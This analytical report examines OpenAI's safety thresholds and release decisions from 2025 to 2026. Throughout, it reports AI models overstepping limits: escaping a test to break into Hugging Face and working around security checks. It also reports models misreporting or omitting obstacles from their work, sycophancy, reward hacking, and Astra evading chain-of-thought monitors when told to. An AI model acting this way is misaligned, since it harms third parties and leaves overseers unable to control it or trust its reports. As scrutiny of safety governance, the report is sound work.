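OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the highest threshold in its safety framework, whereas Anthropic never announced that one of its models had triggered its promise to pause. OpenAI rated Astra as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later. At that level, the framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had worked out what protections such a model needed. Before the release, OpenAI had delayed parts of its training for weeks and strengthened Astra's protections, so whether it kept its commitment depends on what the framework required and on who judged the protections.

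### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI called its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a living document, and replaced it in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the new version no longer covered persuasion. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the risk through its usage rules.

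Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. The table shows how these thresholds apply to cybersecurity.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a general goal |
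| What OpenAI must do inside the company | Apply High-standard security controls, and guard against misalignment when it uses the model internally on a large scale | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| What OpenAI must do before release | Have safeguards against misuse that sufficiently reduce the risk | The same, with sufficient safeguards already in place during development |

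The Critical rules begin during development because a model at that level could do harm before anyone sells it, either by acting on its own or if someone steals it. But in April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard. It said that none of its models were at that level and that it expected to update the framework before any reached it.

To test whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance, sometimes followed by "deep dives" such as testing by human experts. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff weighs the scores along with all the other evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The executive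 who would have to order a halt can therefore also decide that none is needed, unless the board intervenes.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay written when the 2025 version was new, objected that the framework was too vague to be much of a commitment. OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The essay pointed out that this standard would be adequate for any dangerous capability, but the framework did not specify how much assurance would be sufficient. The 2023 version had promised independent audits of test results, which the essay accused OpenAI of ignoring. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them, a policy the essay called weaker but more honest.

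### The clause about rivals

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. In that case it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of capability, under four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
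- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause relies on marginal risk, the harm that one more release adds to what would have happened anyway. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a serious cyberattack, and a rival's unprotected model gives each of them a 2% chance of success, so that 20 succeed on average. If OpenAI's model is no better than the rival's, loosening its safeguards adds almost no harm, because the attackers already have a tool at least as good. If OpenAI's model would raise their chances to 3%, loosening its safeguards could add ten successful attacks. The argument therefore works best for a company whose model is no more capable than its rival's, but OpenAI is usually trying to be ahead.

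This exception is narrower than Anthropic's lead condition, since a fast rival with good protections would not loosen OpenAI's rule. The essay on the rewrite partly approved of the clause, because a company that can publicly adjust its requirements may find it easier to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but it doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rivals. Even if OpenAI did, the condition would require little when the rival had no safeguards, because almost any safeguards would meet it. The main restraint would then be OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk.

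The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of V3.2 in December 2025 shows how the clause might work in practice. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone could download and run it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says that the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing, mentioned no safety evaluations before release. DeepSeek might have tested the model and kept the results private. The article says V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but raises the concern that such silence would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners. They could argue that if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, they may as well release another.

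V3.2 would not have satisfied OpenAI's conditions, because a gap in a document does not prove that the company skipped its tests, and a model that is not dangerous cannot trigger the clause. A more capable open model might satisfy them. Outsiders could download it and measure its abilities, and OpenAI would have little trouble showing that it lacked comparable safeguards, because users can easily remove the guardrails from an open model.

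Closed models are much harder to check. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position can hardly claim to have rigorously confirmed that a closed rival is careless.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's rating and release. Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it has no separate duty to announce that a rival's model changed the group's judgement.

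Google DeepMind's 2024 framework and Anthropic's lead condition leave similar room for interpretation. A determined executive at any of the three companies could probably find a reading that allows a launch.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's cyber thresholds first caused a public dispute in February 2026, over GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI believed the model had put it ahead of its competitors in AI coding.

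The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Such a release could have violated a California law, SB 53, as Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Since January, the law had required major AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish and barred them from making misleading statements about compliance. A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars.

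OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the model's system card, published on launch day. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

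The framework's wording partly supports both sides. The safeguards it requires for High cyber models include protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the adjacent description of the danger, not in the list of safeguards. This favours the Midas Project. But the framework also lets OpenAI address the danger of misalignment by showing that a model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied and then tried to meet it with the same tests.

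Those tests were the weaker part of OpenAI's defence. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI could also have settled the wording well before the launch, since the essay on the rewrite had already described the trigger for these safeguards as unclear.

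The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 set a very low floor, because a company may adopt any plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. An ambiguous plan lowers that floor further, since the company can choose its preferred reading after building the model.

### Had a model already reached Critical?

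In July two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted several people who thought the break-in met the definition of Critical. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met it, and Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

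Johnston also saw how OpenAI might disagree. One way for a model to qualify as Critical is to be able to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough. A model might have to show that it could take deep control of an operating system. However, a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, and that test does not mention severity. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack was not novel or that the target was not well defended.

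OpenAI did not publicly make either argument. When asked whether the models had met the standard, a spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not given the unreleased model that rating.

The break-in also weakened the argument OpenAI had made in February. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy even on a narrow definition. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. GPT-5.3-Codex may have lacked that autonomy, but OpenAI could no longer make the same argument about its newer models.

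### What stopped in August

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before, after several days of evaluations. It disclosed the result quickly and acted before it had proof, which is what a cautious tripwire should make a company do. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, but let compliant work continue.

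OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and another on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Together, the three posts describe four interruptions. Two involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | When it resumed |
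|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | Case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure its research systems after the break-in | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To set higher safety and security standards and gather more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
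| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Astra's possible Critical rating | As each piece of work complied; much was still paused on 18 August |

Only the pause in non-compliant Astra work clearly followed from the threshold. In August, OpenAI cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the two-week training pause. Its September post connected that pause with the break-in. A company whose models have just attacked another firm has good reason to stop and secure its systems, with or without a framework, so the two-week pause cannot be attributed entirely to the framework.

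The interruptions were probably expensive. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. All of these figures come from OpenAI. In its August and September posts, the company did not estimate its lost revenue or give Astra's original launch date, so outsiders cannot work out how long the threshold delayed the release.

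OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, four days after restarting its largest run. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point, but it had stopped more work earlier because a Critical rating was possible.

### The release

OpenAI assessed Astra against its 2025 definition of Critical instead of changing the definition to keep the model below the threshold, and it gathered evidence that made the higher rating hard to avoid. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI could have called the result unreliable and chosen the lower rating. Instead, it built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In assessments led by human experts, Astra found unknown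 flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. That left about one request in twelve for other defences to catch, such as the software that screens conversations for misuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

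These results are encouraging, but they come from the developer's own tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises it is being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

One of the backup protections, monitoring Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), had also become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI noted that most of this evidence came from such deliberate attempts, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. The better behaviour may well outweigh the weaker monitoring, but OpenAI was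 then relying more heavily on that behaviour, which is hard to establish by testing.

OpenAI began the release on 3 September and restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing code that shows a flaw can be exploited. A group of testers got access to those functions first, and OpenAI planned to include more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

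Restricting these functions cost OpenAI much less than holding back the whole model would have, because most customers could still buy the rest of what Astra offered. It was also a sensible response, since the danger came from one kind of ability. But the standard version still contains that ability, so the restriction protects people only as long as users cannot get around the refusals and filters.

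### Safeguards or a halt

OpenAI argues that the framework always required safeguards and never a ban. The text largely supports this. It requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model and does not forbid its release. The halt applies only until OpenAI has specified what would meet the Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI described the framework as a guide for spotting new capabilities and planning how to respond. It said it had followed the same approach in June 2025, when it strengthened its protections as its models approached the High threshold for biology. It also argued that models like Astra can help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, a benefit that a ban would delay.

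OpenAI can also defend the work it continued in August. The duty to halt applies to a model that reaches Critical, and until 1 September the company had said only that Astra might have done so. But OpenAI decides when to make the formal rating. If a halt begins only at that point, the company can use the weeks before it to prepare protections that make the halt unnecessary. That preparation may be useful, but the halt that the framework seemed to promise would never happen.

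OpenAI was also late in writing the standard. In April 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI said that Astra might have reached Critical, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was still in progress. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described the protections that such a model needed without citing a revised framework. It judged those protections by whether they would "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase it used for High models. The public therefore learned how OpenAI understood the Critical standard two days before the launch, and learned it from OpenAI itself. OpenAI had both written the standard and decided that its own model met it.

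OpenAI could have published a provisional standard and revised it as it learned. It had almost 16 months between publishing the framework and the first warning about Astra, and for the last six it was already treating its models as High in cybersecurity. It did have a reasonable excuse for the delay. Nobody at OpenAI had seen a Critical model in 2025, so rules written too early might have required the wrong protections, and the break-in taught the company about weaknesses it might not have thought to write down. But because OpenAI left the response blank, it had to decide on one while a valuable model was awaiting release.

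The threshold led OpenAI to disclose a worrying result within a day and to stop Astra work that lacked adequate security. The restrictions on cyber functions would also have been harder to justify to customers without a published rating. But the threshold did not give anyone outside OpenAI the authority to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. On 7 August the company said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but such tests leave the developer to decide whether to release the model.

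On 18 November, OpenAI published a broader account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It sets out protections for three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. This is a better basis for judging the next model than a post written two days before a launch. OpenAI had already needed such a basis in September, when it shelved the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

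### A threshold for every company

In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all frontier developers adopt shared capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. It argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing ground to careless ones, and cited its own pause in training and evaluation in September "at a real competitive cost". This argument fits the race models, in which a delay hurts a company less if its rivals have to wait too. Shared thresholds would also remove much of the need for a clause about rivals.

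OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. A perplexity score leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "all severity levels", but it measures general ability and would not show whether a model could attack a well-defended system.

Companies would also struggle to compare their scores. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this problem and also that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without approaching the threshold. OpenAI published its own scores to help establish a common measure, but calculated them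 with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

OpenAI wants the main criterion for the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but OpenAI did not propose a cutoff, so it is unclear whether Astra would have passed. InfoCom noted that the proposal also left open what role governments would play. Auditing a perplexity threshold would require an outside body to run every company's models on the same text, and the companies would have to keep that text out of their training data.

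## Two OpenAI release decisions: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, so a model can flatter users or misreport its own work without coming near any of the framework's thresholds. For faults like these, OpenAI relies on a release gate, a decision point at which a model ships only if it passes certain tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its own testers had doubts. It later promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and seventeen months after the GPT-4o update it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its most advanced model.

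### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

The GPT-4o update reached all users on 25 April 2025 and made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval above all else, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who rate a model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged a possible risk to mental health, which later became the subject of lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm.

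The fault probably came from reinforcement learning, during which OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If feedback has a weight of 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72. The two answers tie at 25%. Raising the weight by four percentage points would leave the honest answer ahead, but two such adjustments would bring it to 28%, and training would then favour the flattering answer.

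### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI's post-mortem is detailed enough to reconstruct the evidence that its managers had when they decided to release the update.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |
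| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | These mostly concerned harm by malicious users |
| Tests for sycophancy | The release process had none |

OpenAI considered withholding the update based only on the testers' unease. The company launched it because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

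The user trials were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in the trial because it flatters. The trials also recorded people's immediate reactions, but the harm from bad advice may come weeks later. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

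User preference is also a commercial measure. The A/B tests tracked how much people used the model and how they rated it, and a company that sells subscriptions has an interest in both. A manager who delays a popular update gives up a measurable benefit. In April 2025 the only argument for delay was that a few experienced people felt uneasy but could not yet explain why.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no measurement that could show when a model was sycophantic. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests mainly to track overall progress and seldom to stop a launch.

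Without cancelling the update, OpenAI could have held it for a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them, and then written a test for it. A company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off to testers would release very little, because they probably feel that way about many updates.

### The rollback and the promise

OpenAI saw the problem within two days of completing the release. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people could have used the flattering version in that time.

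This correction was fast and fairly easy because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers and the company still had the old version. However, OpenAI could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice.

OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle. The programmer Simon Willison called the company's first explanation "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, which he compared in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Nearly everything outsiders know about the decision comes from that second post, which OpenAI published voluntarily.

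In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

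The promise is incomplete as a tripwire. It sets no threshold for deception and doesn't specify who must stop a launch or who may override that decision. Its main effect is inside the company, where a tester with a vague but serious worry can now point to a public commitment, and a colleague who wants to launch can no longer reply that users were happy. Outsiders can do little to check whether this happens, because they normally don't hear about updates that OpenAI decides not to release.

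### Less time to test

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is a good answer for some kinds of test, since a computer can run thousands of fixed questions through a model overnight, but a company cannot automate a test it has not thought of. In the GPT-4o case, the automated tests missed the flattery, and only experts who had spent time talking to the model noticed anything before the launch.

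For 2026 the evidence on testing time is indirect. After several days of evaluations, OpenAI first warned that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, and it released the model four weeks later. OpenAI's system card for Astra also describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use inside the company. Other models followed quickly. GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller and cheaper model, came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, and the company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, between four and eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

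OpenAI can test one version while it sells another, so the gaps between these launch dates do not measure how many days anyone spent testing a finished model. It is therefore impossible to say whether that time had grown or shrunk since 2025.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The Wall Street Journal reported this first. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly defended the decision.

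OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where the model would handle complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission to perform, without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

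Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra suffered less from "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. Customers would have liked this improvement, but she described a trade-off between persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. An agent that stops every few minutes to ask a question is not much use to someone who wants to hand over a day's work, but one that never stops may delete a file or spend money that its user would have wanted to protect. As with flattery in 2025, the appeal is immediate, while the harm may appear later or go unnoticed, particularly if the agent leaves it out of its report.

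Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but her public remarks included no scores, cutoff or count of the failures. The public also does not know when OpenAI learned of the results, who made the final decision, or whether anyone argued for releasing the model. At first, it was also unclear whether the release had been delayed or cancelled. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release. OpenAI then moved on to another version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

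### Why the gate may have held this time

By September 2026 OpenAI was measuring these faults. The system card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deception of users, including a test of what the model does when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. With these results as a baseline, a decline in the next model would show up as a worse score, so nobody would have to rely on impressions. OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra failed these tests, though Jain's description of its faults closely matches what they test for.

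OpenAI had also made public claims about the same qualities when it launched GPT-6 Astra, calling it "our most aligned model" and advertising a test in which it never went beyond its authorised target. Less than two months later, a successor that overstepped more often would have been awkward to sell. The claim was already open to question because the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, but OpenAI kept the model on sale.

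Public scrutiny was a second likely influence. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an experimental model had accessed an Australian health database. On 17 September, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported further incidents that the company had disclosed. OpenAI said then that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A week later it paused training of its most advanced models. If it had then released a model that it knew overstepped, any accident would have been very hard to defend. In the formula for when a company will wait, such scrutiny raises the share of the harm that the company expects to bear.

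OpenAI also had another model to sell. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference. Schenck (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* that the new model came close to GPT-6 Astra on many benchmarks at one-fifth of the cost. The Italian article *OpenAI lancia GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026) gives an average cost of $5.47 for a scientific research task with GPT-6.1 Sol, against $23.80 with GPT-6 Astra and $23.21 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Sol was better than GPT-6 Sol at following explicit restrictions, reporting that a search tool was broken and avoiding unauthorised results. If so, OpenAI could launch a model that had improved in the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse.

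### Was the cancellation cheap?

A sceptic can use the last two points to argue that the gate was never under much pressure. Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model could still buy GPT-6 Astra, and those who wanted better value had GPT-6.1 Sol. They missed only one upgrade to Astra, and OpenAI released the next, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched in October. Announcing the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also had publicity value, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day and the industry was under pressure to show restraint.

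The sceptic's case has weaknesses. GPT-6.1 Sol roughly matched GPT-6 Astra, so it could not replace a model that was supposed to be stronger. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days before the announcement, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" between the two companies for business customers. The publicity was also mixed, since OpenAI had to admit that its newest model was more deceptive than the one it was already selling.

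The GPT-4o episode is a better reason to doubt that low cost fully explains why OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding the GPT-4o update would have cost even less, because OpenAI had barely announced it and could have kept the version already in ChatGPT, which it restored within days. OpenAI launched the update anyway because it did not see enough danger to justify even a tiny loss. By 2026, it had tests that could detect a similar kind of danger, and the public was looking for it. A low cost may have made it easier to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI still needed a reason to do so.

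The remaining rival explanation, publicity, is harder to rule out because testing and public scrutiny both increased between the two decisions, and either could have changed the outcome.

### The same gate seven weeks later

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but then released GPT-6.2 Astra with a weakness in the same area, which is some evidence about how firm the standard was. One of Jain's two main complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra was how it reported its work to users. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this called "Blocker Deception".

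OpenAI may have held GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of what the model did, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse overall. OpenAI also disclosed the weakness, as it had promised in 2025. But the company may instead have lowered its standard after almost eleven weeks without a new flagship. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra.

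Mowshowitz is unimpressed by the similar scores on the other tests. He expects alignment to become harder and alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks a model that only matches its predecessor is falling behind. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which supports his expectation about the tests.

The model may have improved at staying within its task. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, when a user's intent is unclear, it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. The guidance also gives developers instructions that make the model keep working under reasonable, reversible assumptions and check in before doing anything destructive. That seems a sensible compromise, though it also shows how much customers want the persistence that caused trouble in the previous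 version.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured a related fault called reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in a test to get a high score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model in the assessment, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan has worked with OpenAI on other safety tests, but says that it funds its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. The low rate is reassuring about the model's conduct during a task, but is weaker evidence that its report afterwards is complete.

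### Evidence that would settle it

OpenAI could answer much of the sceptic's case with records it probably has. Dated messages would show whether managers decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra before they knew GPT-6.1 Sol would be ready for the conference. If they did, Sol's availability cannot have been the reason. Sales forecasts from August or September would show how much revenue the company expected to lose by withholding Astra, with and without Sol as a cheaper substitute.

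To check the standard, outsiders would need the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, the cutoff, and the date OpenAI set it. If OpenAI set the cutoff before the results came in, and GPT-6.1 Astra missed it while GPT-6.2 Astra met it, that would be strong evidence that the gate worked. If both models missed the cutoff, or if OpenAI chose it after the results came in, the circumstances probably influenced the September decision more than the standard did.

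Only other cases can separate the effect of the tests from the effect of publicity. OpenAI's promise of May 2025 applies to every launch, including minor updates that attract no press attention. A list of the updates OpenAI has blocked since then, with dates and reasons, would show whether the tests also stop releases when there is little publicity. If GPT-6.1 Astra were the only entry, it would be hard to credit the tests alone, because OpenAI stopped it in the same month that it disclosed a series of incidents and paused its own training.

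## OpenAI's internal alarms before and after the Hugging Face break-in

A developer's staff and testing systems run a model for months before it reaches the release gate at the end of development, and the tripwires that matter during this time are behavioural alerts. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI paused a model built for long tasks after staff trying it out saw it misbehave. But over the same months, agents in training runs and cybersecurity tests gave several warnings that did not lead to a lasting halt, and in July they broke into Hugging Face.

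### The model that kept going

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, and OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

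In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The public benchmark it was working on asks entrants to post to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's, and spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to prevent this. In another task, it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check that blocked its first attempt. It openly described what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable, so a safeguard that approves or blocks actions one at a time may miss their combined effect.

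OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed any of this. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user.

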